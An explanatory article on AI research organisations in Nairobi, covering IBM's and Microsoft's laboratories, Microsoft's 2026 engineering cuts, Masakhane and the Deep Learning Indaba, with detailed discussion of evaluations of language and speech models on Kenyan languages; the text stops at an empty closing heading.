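# AI research in Nairobi: IBM Research Africa, Microsoft, Masakhane, the Deep Learning Indaba and CIPIT

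## The organisations and how they came to Nairobi

Two kinds of organisation do research on artificial intelligence in Nairobi, the capital of Kenya. Foreign technology companies, above all IBM and Microsoft, have opened laboratories in the city since 2013. African researchers have built CIPIT, a law-and-technology centre at Strathmore University; the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual machine-learning school; and Masakhane, a volunteer community that works on African languages. The names are easy to confuse, partly because Microsoft has run three operations in Nairobi, two of them in the same office tower.

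| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2012 | CIPIT holds its inaugural event; Kenya and IBM announce a research laboratory |
| 8 November 2013 | IBM's Nairobi laboratory officially opens |
| 2016 | IBM opens a second African laboratory, in Johannesburg |
| 2019 | Microsoft launches the Africa Development Centre (ADC) in Nairobi and Lagos; Kenya hosts the Deep Learning Indaba |
| March 2022 | Microsoft launches the Microsoft Africa Research Institute (MARI) in Nairobi |
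| November 2022 | Microsoft extends its AI for Good Lab to Nairobi and Cairo |
| May 2024 | MARI now goes by the name Microsoft Research Africa, Nairobi |
| October 2026 | Microsoft confirms proposed cuts to its Nairobi engineering operations |

### CIPIT

Strathmore, a private university, launched the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT) with an inaugural event in August 2012, according to a CIPIT post marking the centre's fifth birthday. CIPIT's *Who We Are* gives its original purpose as advancing knowledge of intellectual property, the branch of law that covers patents, copyright and trade marks. In its early years, staff ran an intellectual-property clinic and a course in drafting patents. They also built public databases of trade marks and granted patents, and a repository of Kenyan intellectual-property rulings. After five years, CIPIT still described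 itself as the only university-based centre of its kind in East and Central Africa.

CIPIT later began studying the rules around AI and digital identity, along with data governance and cyber law. Its stated mission is to share knowledge of how technology law and policy affect innovation, human rights and development in Africa. A Kenyan university runs the centre, but its funding comes from joint research projects with outside partners.

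### IBM Research Africa

On 13 August 2012, Kenya's president, Mwai Kibaki, and IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, signed a memorandum of understanding for IBM's first research laboratory in Africa. At the press conference, Robert Morris, IBM's vice president for services research, said IBM chose Kenya because of Vision 2030, the government's long-term development plan (Ageng'o, 2012, *IBM Opens its 12th Research Lab Globally in Nairobi, Kenya*). The government wanted Kenya to become Africa's leading hub for information technology.

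News reports said IBM and the Kenyan government would split the cost. In a press release, the Kenya ICT Board, the state corporation for information technology, said each partner would contribute $10 million over five years. Kariuki (2012), in *Kenya becomes the first African beneficiary of IBM research lab*, quoted the release in full on a Kenyan technology-policy mailing list. Bitange Ndemo, the permanent secretary at the information ministry, put Kenya's share at $2 million a year, which is the same total. According to IOL, a South African news site, IBM named no figure, and Morris would only call the investment "significant". The figure for IBM's share therefore comes only from the Kenyan government, and both shares are promises made in August 2012, not records of spending.

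The division of labour was more definite. According to Clark (2012), in *IBM to invest in research laboratory in Kenya*, Kenya would cover overheads and local research staff costs, while IBM would bring technology, senior scientists and access to its intellectual property. The ICT Board added that Kenya would provide the physical space, that IBM would operate the laboratory as part of its global network, and that the two would jointly govern it and set its research agenda. Ndemo said they would also share the copyright in its output. On paper, the laboratory was therefore as much a public project as a company one. The sums were small for IBM, which then spent about $6.5 billion a year on research worldwide; $2 million is roughly 0.03 per cent of that.

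Some accounts date the laboratory's founding to 2012 and others to 2013, and both dates have some basis. The 2012 press release announced an "opening", but at that point there was only a memorandum and a site at the Catholic University of Eastern Africa. Researchers then worked on projects for about a year while builders finished the premises. President Uhuru Kenyatta took part in the official opening on 8 November 2013. IBM (2013) describes a facility of 2,000 square metres with its own cloud-computing hub and an initial team that included 20 people with doctorates. It was the company's twelfth research laboratory worldwide, and IBM called it the first commercial technology research facility in Africa.

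As Ageng'o described it in 2012, the first research agenda had three headings, none of which mentioned AI. Under "next generation public sector", researchers would analyse government data to cut the cost of social services and detect fraud. "Smarter cities" would initially cover water and traffic. "Human capacity development" meant raising technical skills by working with selected universities, agencies and companies. By the time the lab opened, IBM had added "cognitive computing", its term for systems that combine learning and reasoning to help experts make decisions in fields such as healthcare and finance.

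The laboratory's first showpiece was a traffic project. Osamuyimen Stewart, a Nigerian-born IBM researcher then due to head the laboratory, explained the method in an interview with Gomes (2013). A local internet provider streamed low-resolution pictures from 36 cameras in central Nairobi. IBM's software identified the cars, computed their speed and used those readings to estimate conditions on roads without cameras. Drivers received the results on their phones. IBM launched a public trial under the name Twende Twende, Swahili for "let's go". By then the director was Kamal Bhattacharya, a physicist who had moved from Bangalore in 2012 to start the laboratory, as Levine recounts in *IBM Technology at Work in Africa*.

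IBM opened a second African laboratory in 2016 at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. As in Nairobi, the government was involved, in this case through a ten-year investment programme of South Africa's trade and industry department, TechCentral reported. Kenya's president spoke at the Nairobi partnership's tenth anniversary, where he reviewed the decade of collaboration and asked for a "broader conversation" about public services. The Office of the President of Kenya published his remarks as *During the IBM Research Africa Labs 10th Anniversary Celebrations*.

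### The Indaba and Masakhane

African machine-learning researchers were organising across borders in the same decade. The Deep Learning Indaba is an annual school and conference for these researchers and for students. Kenya hosted it in 2019, but it has no permanent laboratory in Nairobi.

Masakhane is a pan-African volunteer research community that works on language technology for African languages. Jacki O'Neill, who directs Microsoft's Nairobi laboratory, described it to Microsoft Research (2024) as one of the communities creating datasets that models can use to learn those languages.

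### Microsoft's three bodies

In 2019, Microsoft launched the Africa Development Centre, with sites in Nairobi and Lagos, Nigeria. It was the company's first and by far its largest research-and-engineering venture in Nairobi. In *Furthering our investment in Africa*, Microsoft called it a "premier centre of engineering" and said it expected to invest $100 million over the first five years. It planned to have 100 full-time engineers by the end of 2019 and 500 across the two cities by 2023. Teams from Windows and Microsoft's AI services would get the centre started.

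By March 2022, when the centre moved into its own offices at Dunhill Towers in Nairobi, Microsoft (2022) counted more than 450 full-time employees. This figure is not directly comparable with the target of 500 engineers because it included people in other jobs, such as market research, and Microsoft did not make clear whether it also included the Lagos staff.

The research laboratory grew out of the engineering centre. O'Neill, a specialist in how people use computers, was working at Microsoft's research laboratory in Bangalore when she heard that the ADC was opening. She thought the absence of any African research was "a bit of a hole in our portfolio", and made slides proposing a research group within the ADC. At the end of February 2020 she flew to Nairobi and Lagos to choose between them. Jack Ngare, who ran the Nairobi centre, was keen, and she secured funding just before the scale of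 the pandemic became clear. She told the interviewer she was not sure she would have got it two weeks later.

Microsoft announced the Microsoft Africa Research Institute (MARI) on 25 March 2022. By then its staff had finished a first study, of how small and medium-sized African businesses were adopting digital tools. The institute planned to research AI, machine learning, computer systems and human-computer interaction, and to apply them to health, work and society. Its plans included language technology for Swahili and for Sheng, the urban slang of Nairobi. Microsoft also awarded three fellowships to doctoral students at African universities, who would spend part of 2022 as interns at the institute.

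In May 2024 the institute was operating under a new name, Microsoft Research Africa, Nairobi. Microsoft Research (2024) writes on the laboratory's website that the institute has moved into Microsoft Research, the company's worldwide research division, and keeps its original mission. The laboratory is still in Dunhill Towers, the building the ADC had moved into, and occupies the seventh floor. According to Microsoft Research, the laboratory's aim in 2026 is to make AI models and tools that are "globally equitable, inclusive, and meaningful" for the communities that use them.

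The website listed only eight people in April 2026, including O'Neill. Seven of them also co-wrote *Introducing the Microsoft Africa Research Institute (MARI)*, an early presentation of the institute by O'Neill, Awori and colleagues, so the core of the team has stayed together through the change of name.

The third body is the AI for Good Lab, based in Redmond, Washington, which works with charities and governments to apply AI to social and environmental problems. It expanded to Nairobi and Cairo, its first sites outside its home base, at the time of the United Nations climate conference in Egypt. In *Closing the climate data divide in the Global South* (2022), Microsoft argued that poorer countries lack both reliable climate data and people to analyse it; by its own research, Africa had one data scientist for every 14 in the Global North. The new staff would work on climate resilience using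 satellite images from the company Planet Labs, and a council of African organisations would nominate the problems. Microsoft's *Accelerating AI opportunity and climate solutions in Africa* (2024) describes the lab's work with an early partner, the Nairobi nonprofit CETRAD, on water management in northern Kenya.

### Laboratories and engineering centres

Staff at a research laboratory choose questions whose answers nobody yet knows, test ideas and publish papers or data, and a good result may not lead to a product. Engineers at a development centre build, test and maintain software that the company sells or runs. They may be just as skilled and may use machine learning all day, but a manager will judge them by whether the product works and ships on time.

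Microsoft's own descriptions largely fit this distinction between engineering and research. Ngare spoke of hiring people to help develop products that run on more than a billion devices, whereas MARI's announced purpose was to "advance scientific knowledge in the field of computer science". The two kinds of work overlap in practice. O'Neill's team writes papers, but it has also advised the group that brings Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to new languages. Still, they have separate staff and management, and when Microsoft confirmed "proposed changes" in October 2026, as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported, it was referring to its engineering operations.

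### The language problem

The companies' work overlaps with that of the African networks most often in natural language processing (NLP). This field covers computer methods for handling written or spoken language, from translation to speech recognition.

An office worker in Nairobi might text *Niko kwa meeting, nitakucall baadaye*, or "I'm in a meeting, I'll call you later." The sentence follows Swahili grammar, but "meeting" is English, and *nitakucall* adds the Swahili prefixes for "I", "will" and "you" to an English verb. Mixing languages within a conversation or a sentence is called code-switching. People in Nairobi do it constantly, and they mix in Sheng too. A program that learned its Swahili from newspapers, or that learned only English, may have had no examples of *nitakucall* in its training data, so it can wrongly transcribe or translate a sentence that any Nairobi teenager would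 understand.

The third term, low-resource language, means a language with little text, speech or labelled data for training or testing a model. Labelled data consists of examples to which people have added the right answer, such as a recording with its transcript. Languages are low-resource to different degrees. O'Neill places French and German at the high end and Swahili in the middle, and gives Luo, which people speak in western Kenya, as an example of a smaller language. Yet Kiplangat Korir of MsingiAI, who helped to build an open-source system that reads Swahili aloud, was billed at a seminar at Microsoft's laboratory in April 2026 as working on a "low-resource African language". Both descriptions can be fair, because a language may have plenty of written text but lack clean recordings of the way Kenyans speak it, including their code-switching.

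### Who should build the capacity?

Observers disagree about who should collect those recordings, train people to use them and maintain the first models. Stewart, speaking for the IBM laboratory before it opened, said he had left Africa 25 years earlier because it had no such place, and that the best students would no longer need to go to England or America. He wanted "co-creation" between multinational companies and Africans, and did not think that only Africans would build Africa. Korir made the contrary case in a seminar talk at Microsoft, arguing that open, Africa-led work is the only sustainable way to develop voice technology that serves the continent.

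The distinction between company laboratories and institutions that African researchers run themselves is not absolute. The Kenyan state agreed to pay for half of IBM's laboratory, O'Neill describes her Nairobi team as "all local", and CIPIT depends on its partners' projects. The two kinds of organisation differ in who can decide to end the work. The question is which of them produces lasting research capacity.

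## The case for company laboratories, and what happens when companies cut back

Supporters of company laboratories argue that a multinational can give African scientists a good salary, powerful computers and the chance to publish without making them emigrate. Osamuyimen Stewart, who had left the continent himself, drew on that experience to make the argument for IBM. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a more commercial argument in December 2022, when he described Africa as a growing pool of talent at a time when population growth was declining elsewhere, as Dzirutwe (2024) reported for Reuters. If Smith was right, Microsoft was in Nairobi because it needed the engineers, which is often a stronger reason to stay than generosity.

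Microsoft Research also says that its Nairobi laboratory aims to strengthen research in African universities, and it offers mentoring, help with curricula, summer schools and places for visiting scholars. Tavonga Siyavora of Google went further, describing a "Foundry Model" in the abstract of a talk for the laboratory's April 2026 seminar. In this model, local communities lead the work on data, experienced researchers from around the world mentor them, and any start-up can use the results. On this view, it is a mistake to choose between company laboratories and community projects, because each supplies what the other lacks.

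Microsoft's laboratory has published enough work to test some of these claims.

### Language models and Nairobi WhatsApp messages

*Beyond Metrics* (Ochieng, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) tested seven large language models on real chat messages from Nairobi. Millicent Ochieng works at the Nairobi laboratory and is proficient in the languages of the chats. Researchers on an earlier health project had collected the messages, with members' consent, from two WhatsApp groups for young people living with HIV in the city's informal settlements. Ochieng's team wanted to help the medical facilitator who moderated the groups, for example by flagging negative messages, so it asked each model to label every message positive, negative or neutral and to explain why.

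The team dropped messages of fewer than three words, which left 3,719. Only 1,381 of these were entirely in English. Many of the others mixed English, Swahili and Sheng, and contained the abbreviations and misspellings common in chat. Human annotators had labelled 3,501 messages neutral, 137 negative and 80 positive.

The team scored the models using weighted F1. For the negative label, precision is the share of messages the model labels negative that are truly negative, and recall is the share of truly negative messages that the model labels negative. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for the three labels, giving more weight to more common labels.

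Mistral-7b, a small open model from the French company Mistral AI, ranked first, with GPT-4 close behind and Llama-2-70b last. This ranking deserves little weight because 94 per cent of the messages were neutral. A program that labelled every message neutral would have a weighted F1 of about 0.91 without ever flagging anything for the facilitator. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo did best on the rare negative messages.

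The closer reading that followed is more useful. Ochieng read 261 messages alongside the models' explanations and analysed them in detail with Jacki O'Neill, the laboratory's director. Three other native speakers checked 15 of the messages. One message read *Kama hauko shule shindaapo*, "If you are not in school, stay there". It is a put-down, meaning that someone who is out of school has no business joining the discussion. GPT-4 translated it correctly but labelled it neutral advice. Gemma-7b, a Google model, correctly labelled it negative but translated it as "You are not going to school today". A count of correct labels alone would rank Gemma above GPT-4 on this message, even though Gemma mistranslated it.

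Another member of the group was bored and signed off with "gud 9t", for "good night". Gemma-7b again chose the correct label, negative, but its explanation wrongly defined "9t" as a Sheng expression for feeling sick. All seven models also had trouble with an English chain message ("Send to everyone you love..."), which they labelled positive although the human annotators saw only an instruction to forward it.

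Ochieng, Thieme and colleagues (2025) relabelled the same chats in *Reasoning Beyond Labels*. Two Kenyan annotators aged 20 to 24 read 6,197 messages and disagreed on only 76. They labelled about a quarter of the messages they agreed on as positive or negative, compared with 6 per cent in the 2024 set. Some of that gap may come from the very short messages that the first study left out, since a lone "Hahaha" can count as positive. But the gap also fits the team's main argument that a message's sentiment depends on context and that a single fixed label often misses it.

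GPT-4-32k and Mistral-7B both scored 0.90 on the agreed messages. To make the task harder, the team had GPT-4 rewrite 1,547 positive or negative messages to reverse the feeling, for example from *Napenda wazo lako* ("I like your idea") to *Sipendi wazo lako* ("I dislike your idea"). A model that understood the original should be able to follow the change. Some models returned no valid label for many of the rewritten messages, so the team multiplied each model's F1 score by its share of messages with a valid label and called the result "effective F1".

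| Model | Effective F1 before the rewrite | Effective F1 after | Share of rewritten messages labelled | F1 on those it labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.96 | 0.98 | 100% | 0.98 |
| GPT-4-32k | 0.97 | 0.98 | 100% | 0.98 |
| Phi-4 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 99.5% | 0.79 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.94 | 0.47 | 47.6% | 0.98 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 0.47 | 47.6% | 0.98 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 47.4% | 0.93 |
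| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.78 | 0.35 | 37.6% | 0.93 |

The first three columns of figures come from Ochieng and colleagues; the last is the "after" score divided by the share labelled. They took the falls as a sign that the open models are brittle, and blamed both wrong labels and missing ones. The last column suggests that missing labels caused nearly all of the falls. Gemma, Mistral, OpenChat and LLaMA were right about most of the messages they labelled, although those may have been the easy ones. Leaving messages unlabelled is a real failure, because a facilitator can't use an empty result, but it is different from misreading Sheng. Oddly, three models from different developers labelled almost the same percentage of messages, so something in the prompts or the rewritten messages may have caused the same problem in all three. Phi-4, Microsoft's small model, is the only one that labelled nearly everything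 and got a good deal of it wrong.

The test also favored the GPT-4 models, because GPT-4 wrote the new messages and chose the best version of each. The two GPT-4 models were the only ones whose scores rose. Six people rated a sample of 50 rewrites 0.68 out of 1 for naturalness, while GPT-4, acting as judge, gave them 0.97. GPT-4 had often turned slang into English or textbook Swahili, so the harder test contained less of the language that makes these chats difficult.

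Newer models have replaced most of those in both studies, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The papers are still fairly good evidence for the value of company laboratories. A researcher based in Nairobi was first author of both, with co-authors elsewhere in Microsoft and at universities in the United States and Britain, and the work needed somebody who could recognise the insult in *shindaapo*. But the chats came from a university-linked health project, not from Microsoft, and they are too sensitive to publish, so other researchers have to ask for access.

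### Speech recognition in six Kenyan languages

Outsiders can use the laboratory's speech work more easily. Microsoft Research's *Paza* introduces models that turn speech into text in Swahili, Dholuo (the language of the Luo), Kalenjin, Kikuyu, Maasai and Somali. The name comes from *paza sauti*, Swahili for "raise your voice". The work grew out of a project with the organisation Digital Green to build AI tools for farmers in Africa and India. Field teams found that existing speech systems did not recognise many local languages and often misunderstood local accents.

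The team fine-tuned three existing models, which means it continued their training on a smaller set of recordings in the six languages. It adjusted only the parts of Microsoft's Phi-4 that process audio. For Meta's MMS, it trained a small add-on for each language and left the shared model largely unchanged. It trained OpenAI's Whisper on all six languages together and added a clean-up step because Whisper sometimes outputs words that nobody spoke. Farmers tried early Kikuyu and Swahili versions on their phones and said which mistakes were most disruptive, and the team used their comments in the next round of training.

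In the team's tests, all three models were more accurate than the versions it started from. The team also set up PazaBench, a public ranking of speech-recognition systems. It covered 39 African languages at launch, and Microsoft Research's *PazaBench Leaderboard* later covered 61 languages and 53 models.

The ranking reports speed, word error rate and character error rate. Suppose someone says *nitakucall baadaye* ("I'll call you later") and the system writes *nitakukol baadaye*. One of the two words is wrong, so the word error rate is 50 per cent. Only three of the 18 characters, counting the space, need correcting, so the character error rate is about 17 per cent. In a language that puts "I", "will" and "you" into a single word, the word error rate can make a nearly correct transcript look very poor. But one wrong character in a prefix can change who is calling whom while barely raising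 the character error rate.

The laboratory runs this ranking and enters its own models in it. It trained those models partly on public recordings, and the ranking also uses public recordings, so its models may have an advantage over systems trained on little Kenyan speech. An independent test would be more convincing.

In the acknowledgements, Microsoft Research thanks the makers of African Next Voices Kenya, Mozilla Common Voice, Naija Voices and several other speech collections. People outside the laboratory, many of them volunteers or members of African research groups, had recorded much of the speech. Microsoft contributed its engineers' time, some private data, the computing and one of the three starting models. Siyavora's description of a division of labour fits this project well, but it also means that the laboratory could not have done the work alone.

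### Six doctoral fellows

The laboratory's most direct contribution to training researchers is its doctoral fellowship. The first three fellows, in 2022, were Dorcas Gicuku, Olalekan Joseph Akintande and Sofia Bourhim. They were the first students at African universities to receive a Microsoft doctoral fellowship. During their three-month internships they worked on climate, fairness in AI and recommender systems, which suggest what to watch or buy. The 2023 fellows were Tezira Wanyana, Naoya Muramatsu and Hasnae Zerouaoui.

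As of April 2026, Microsoft Research listed no fellows after 2023. The fellowships helped six doctoral students while they stayed enrolled at African universities, which is the benefit claimed for company laboratories. But six fellows from across the continent over two years are too few to supply Kenya with a generation of researchers. Most of the Kenyans in technical jobs at Microsoft worked in the engineering centre.

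### The engineering centre, 2019 to 2026

For a few years the Africa Development Centre did what Microsoft had promised. By December 2022, according to Dzirutwe, it had more than 500 engineers in Nairobi and more than 200 in Lagos, well above the company's target for the two cities. The Nairobi teams worked on Microsoft 365, Windows, security and developer tools. Wakoba (2026), in *Microsoft’s Nairobi Engineering Hub Closes, Puts 400 Jobs at Risk*, credits the centre with letting Kenyan engineers work on global products without relocating.

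The first cuts came soon afterwards, in March 2023, when Microsoft dismissed several employees in Nairobi, according to *Microsoft Fires Unknown Number of Devs, Managers in Nairobi* (Abuya, 2023). In May 2024 the company confirmed that it was closing the Lagos centre, about two years after opening dedicated offices there. It laid off most of its Nigerian engineering team in May and July but kept most of the sales team, according to TechCabal.

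In its statement on Lagos, Microsoft called workforce adjustments "a necessary and regular part of managing our business", said that it remained committed to Nigeria's "transformation objectives", and told Techeconomy that there were "no impacts" on the centre in Kenya.

That was true for 29 months. On Monday 12 October 2026, staff at the Nairobi centre learned that their own jobs were at risk. Accounts of the scale differ:

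- Microsoft spoke of "proposed changes to our engineering operations". In the fuller statement that Thome (2026), in *Microsoft’s Africa Development Centre in Nairobi is inexplicably closing down*, reproduced from the trade publication CIO Africa, it said that global changes had "impacted the engineering department in Kenya". It added that it remained "committed to Kenya" and would keep employees there.
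- Employees told CIO Africa that the whole centre was closing. Techweez's *Microsoft Shuts Down Africa Development Centre in Nairobi* (2026) points out that Microsoft neither used the word "closure" nor denied one.
- Wakoba wrote that fewer than 10 of roughly 400 employees might remain.
- The Capital FM story on allAfrica had Microsoft closing only "part" of the centre.

Four days after the announcement, *Microsoft’s Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations* (Whitehead, 2026) still qualified the closure with "reportedly". Microsoft had not given a closing date or any job numbers, or said whether it would transfer anyone. The figure of fewer than 10 remaining staff therefore comes from the press and may be wrong. If it is right, the centre will lose more than 97 per cent of its staff, and the "proposed changes" will differ little from a "closure" in practice.

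Microsoft was under pressure to cut costs across the company. In July it had announced the loss of about 4,800 jobs, or 2.1 per cent of its workforce, according to Capital FM Kenya's *Microsoft to cut about 4,800 jobs globally* (2026). TechCentral's *Microsoft offers voluntary severance to 60 000 staff as AI bill mounts* (2026) reported that, two weeks after the Nairobi news, the company was offering voluntary severance to about 60,000 employees to contain costs as its spending on AI rose sharply. Nothing in these reports suggests that the Nairobi engineers had done poor work. The argument from self-interest is weak here because a company that comes for engineers can decide that it needs them less, or needs the money for something else, and the host country has no say in the decision.

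### Does the research laboratory survive?

Wakoba reported that, as of mid-October, Microsoft had not said whether the changes would affect its Nairobi research laboratory. There are reasons to expect the laboratory to survive. It belongs to Microsoft Research, not the engineering centre, Microsoft's statements mention only engineering, and eight researchers cost little.

There are also reasons to doubt that the laboratory will survive intact. It grew out of the centre and shares its building. Microsoft Research describes a "close relationship between research and product" as part of the laboratory's purpose, and most of the local product teams may soon be gone. The laboratory could also keep its name but lose its staff to voluntary severance. So far, all that can safely be said is that Microsoft has not announced the laboratory's closure.

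### Do the people and skills stay?

Defenders of company laboratories reply that when a company leaves, the engineers who learned their trade there will take their skills to other employers or start firms of their own.

This argument has some merit. People already move between Microsoft and Kenyan employers. Catherine Muraga, for example, who took over the Nairobi centre in 2022, came from an engineering post at Stanbic Bank Kenya. Nairobi benefits from having several hundred people who have built security software and cloud services for a global market, and a bank or start-up that could not have trained them may now be able to hire them.

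Lagos is a less encouraging precedent. Microsoft had promised its Nigerian engineers global careers at home but, according to a person quoted by TechCabal, asked those who kept their jobs to move to Kenya. Anyone who accepted joined the operation that Microsoft is now cutting.

The reply is also stronger for engineering than for research. An engineer who leaves Microsoft can use the same skills at a bank the next month. Research like Ochieng's needs access to the models and to confidential data, and an employer willing to pay someone to spend weeks reading 261 chat messages. Published papers and released speech models would outlast the laboratory, but PazaBench would soon be out of date unless somebody kept adding new systems. The researchers could continue their work in Nairobi only if a university, a public funder or another company employed them.

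William Kabogo, Kenya's minister for information and the digital economy, does not seem to assume that the talent will stay of its own accord. He met a Microsoft delegation on the day the staff heard the news, and said he had stressed "the importance of retaining local talent" and protecting jobs at the centre. According to Thome, the two sides then agreed to draw up a joint plan on AI adoption in government, digital public services, cybersecurity, infrastructure and digital skills, a list that does not include research.

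It was not the focus of the agreement that Kenya and Microsoft had expanded in June, either. *Kenya Expands Microsoft Partnership to Scale AI and Digital Skills Training* (Whitehead, 2026) describes that agreement as a programme of AI and digital skills training for all 47 counties. Such training may reach far more Kenyans than a laboratory could, and many of them may get more out of it. But it teaches people to use systems that others have designed, whereas in its 2012 deal with IBM the Kenyan government had bargained for a share in the research itself.

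## The case for research run by African communities and universities

The organisers of the Deep Learning Indaba want more than a share in a company's research. In their report on the first Indaba, held in 2017, they wrote that Africans were still receiving advances made elsewhere and had to become "owners, shapers and contributors". Microsoft's *Deep Learning Indaba 2018* quotes this passage with approval.

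Masakhane's volunteers make the same case for language technology. *Masakhane* (Orife, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2020) reports that only five of the 2,695 author affiliations at the field's main conferences in a single year were African. Text in African languages is also scarce. In May 2020 Wikipedia had about 6.1 million articles in English, 59,038 in Swahili and none in Dholuo, which has 4.2 million speakers according to *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020).

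Nekoto's team argues that these shortages feed each other. Where a language has plenty of text, engineers can build translation tools. The tools produce more translations and attract more readers, and so more text. French has been round that loop many times and Dholuo has hardly entered it. Outsiders can copy whatever Dholuo text exists, but they can't tell whether a sentence pair is a true translation, and they don't know whom to ask. The team also blames politics, citing the Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o on colonial governments that jailed authors for writing in their own languages. (It was independent Kenya that jailed Ngũgĩ himself, after he staged a play in Kikuyu.)

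Large laboratories took a rival approach, training one model on many languages at once so that data from the well-resourced ones improves results for the rest. Researchers had already done this for English and 102 other languages, using private data for the ten best-resourced African ones. Nekoto and colleagues concede that such models often beat those trained on a single pair of languages. The case for African-run research therefore depends on who can judge a model and who can build on the data afterwards, rather than on producing better models.

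### A week at Kenyatta University

According to the University of Pretoria's *Go Tsamaya Ke Go Bona*, the Indaba began in South Africa and had 650 delegates by its second year. The organisers moved the third Indaba to Kenyatta University in Nairobi, where it ran from 25 to 30 August 2019. A participant's account, *Deep Learning Indaba 2019* (2019), puts attendance at about 700. The Rockefeller Foundation, a sponsor, had expected slightly more than that, from over 30 African countries.

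The Deep Learning Indaba's *Programme* began on Sunday with refresher classes in mathematics and Python for students who had never trained a model. Starting on Monday, the lectures and practical classes progressed from basic neural networks to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Wednesday was for African research, with two poster sessions and talks from IndabaX, the smaller national meetings that local organisers had run in 26 countries over the previous year.

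Kenyans had prominent roles in the event. Paul Wainaina, the university's vice-chancellor, was scheduled to open it with Kathleen Siminyu, a Kenyan organiser of machine-learning communities, and Bitange Ndemo, who had spoken for the government on the IBM deal. Ciira wa Maina of Dedan Kimathi University had a keynote on grassroots research and a Friday workshop where students would build their own sensors and analyse the readings. Prestone Adie led a session on AI in Kenya.

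Companies were also prominent at the Indaba. The first keynote speaker was Aisha Walcott-Bryant of IBM, Microsoft co-hosted an evening for women in the field, and Apple sent a mentoring team. The staff list in *Together We Build African Artificial Intelligence* (Mohamed, Paquet and Moorosi, 2019) shows that two of the leading organisers, Shakir Mohamed and Ulrich Paquet, worked for Google's DeepMind. *#SautiYetu* (Mohamed, 2019) gave "self-ownership" as the reason for organising. In practice, this meant that Africans chose the speakers, and they willingly included people from companies.

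### When Masakhane began

Masakhane came out of these meetings, though accounts differ on which one. The theme of the 2018 Indaba was *Masakhane*, isiZulu for "we build together". Slator's *The Masakhane project puts Africa on the machine translation map* says the theme inspired the founders, the South Africans Jade Abbott and Laura Martinus. VentureBeat's *The Masakhane project wants machine translation and AI to transform Africa*, from November 2019, says the project began earlier that year and came together after lectures and conversations at the Indaba and at the Sauti Yetu NLP Unconference, a language-technology gathering. Orife and colleagues, who include both founders, write that Masakhane was "founded at the Deep Learning Indaba 2019", and Stellenbosch University agrees. "That was where it started," Herman Kamper, who helped organise the Indaba's language session, told Daily Maverick.

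The timetable for that session, published by the Deep Learning Indaba (2019), reconciles most of this. On Thursday 29 August it set aside ten minutes before lunch for a "machine translation pitch", billed as a call to action, and Abbott spoke on the same subject in the afternoon. In their undated slides, *A Focus on Machine Translation for African Languages*, Abbott and Martinus trace their work to weekly reading sessions after the 2018 Indaba. They end by asking the audience to train a model for their own language, and give the address of a code repository already called "masakhane". If these were the slides for Nairobi, the founders already had the name and some of the code when they arrived. The community beyond the founders most likely dates from that Thursday. Its members seem to agree, since they held a third birthday party at the August 2022 Indaba, according to DSFSI's *Mintirho ya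 Vulavula*.

### How the volunteers built translation models

In participatory research, speakers of a language help to choose, make and check the data and models. Their involvement ranges from only supplying data, as in crowd-sourcing, to also helping to define the problem and interpret the results. Masakhane aimed for the fuller involvement.

Anyone could join Masakhane, with or without a degree. The organisers recruited at the Indaba, at meetups and universities, and on Twitter. Masakhane had about 60 contributors in November 2019, 144 participants by mid-February 2020 and more than 400 later that year. Newcomers had no fixed role, so somebody who came hoping to translate school materials might end up training models, with help from a mentor over Slack and a weekly video call. In a survey in February 2020, 86.5 per cent said that the community had helped them to find mentors or collaborators.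 That matches 32 of the 37 people Orife and colleagues report for their voluntary survey, so the figure probably reflects the keenest quarter of the membership.

Most of the text came from JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witness publications with English matched to 101 African languages. Abbott told VentureBeat that it increased the data for one language from 20,000 sentence pairs to a million. But a model trained only on religious literature will translate a clinic leaflet poorly, so members set out to collect other kinds of text. Nigerian participants translated their own writings, including undergraduate theses, into Yoruba and Igbo. A Namibian held sessions with Damara speakers to record phrases about clothing, songs and prayers. A translator at South Africa's parliament helped to extract documents that were public in principle but hard to find in internal systems.

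The organisers wrote a notebook for training translation models, a web page that mixes instructions with code the reader can run. It ran on Google Colab, which gave each user free use of a graphics processor for a few hours. The participant picked a language, and the notebook prepared the sentence pairs, trained a neural network on them and scored the result. It kept a common set of English test sentences out of the training data for every language, so that no model could score well by memorising them. Participants then posted their code, data and scores for others to check. In all, 33 people produced 46 benchmarks, mostly from English into 39 African languages. These 33 were under a tenth of the membership, though others translated, collected text or judged results.

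A distant laboratory would find the judging hardest to copy. The usual automatic score, BLEU, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short runs of words in the machine's translation also occur in a human one. The human translations here were religious texts, so 11 volunteers, often with help from family or friends, corrected 707 machine translations of text from TED talks and a Covid-19 survey in ten days. The team then divided the number of edits by the number of words in the corrected version, a measure called HTER. If the machine writes *Watoto wanasoma kitabu* ("The children are reading a book") and the speaker changes it to *Watoto walisoma vitabu* ("The children read books"), two of three words have changed and the HTER is 0.67.

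| | Swahili | Dholuo |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs for training | 875,558 | 136,459 |
| BLEU on religious text | 48.9 | 34.3 |
| BLEU on TED talks, against speakers' corrections | 60.5 | 7.9 |
| HTER on TED talks | 0.32 | 1.26 |

The Dholuo model looks mediocre but usable on religious text. On the TED talks, the speaker correcting its output made more edits than there were words in the finished sentence, and would have done better to translate from scratch. The fall in quality is worse than the BLEU scores suggest, because a corrected translation keeps whatever the machine got right, which tends to raise the score. For the same reason, Swahili's rise from 49 to 60 doesn't show that the model translated TED talks better than scripture. The samples were also small, between 30 and 120 sentences per language. Still, a team without a Dholuo speaker would have published the score of 34.3 without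 finding the problem, and I think that is some of the best evidence for Masakhane's argument. The volunteers found the failure but didn't fix it, which would take far more Dholuo text.

### Kenyan researchers and their data

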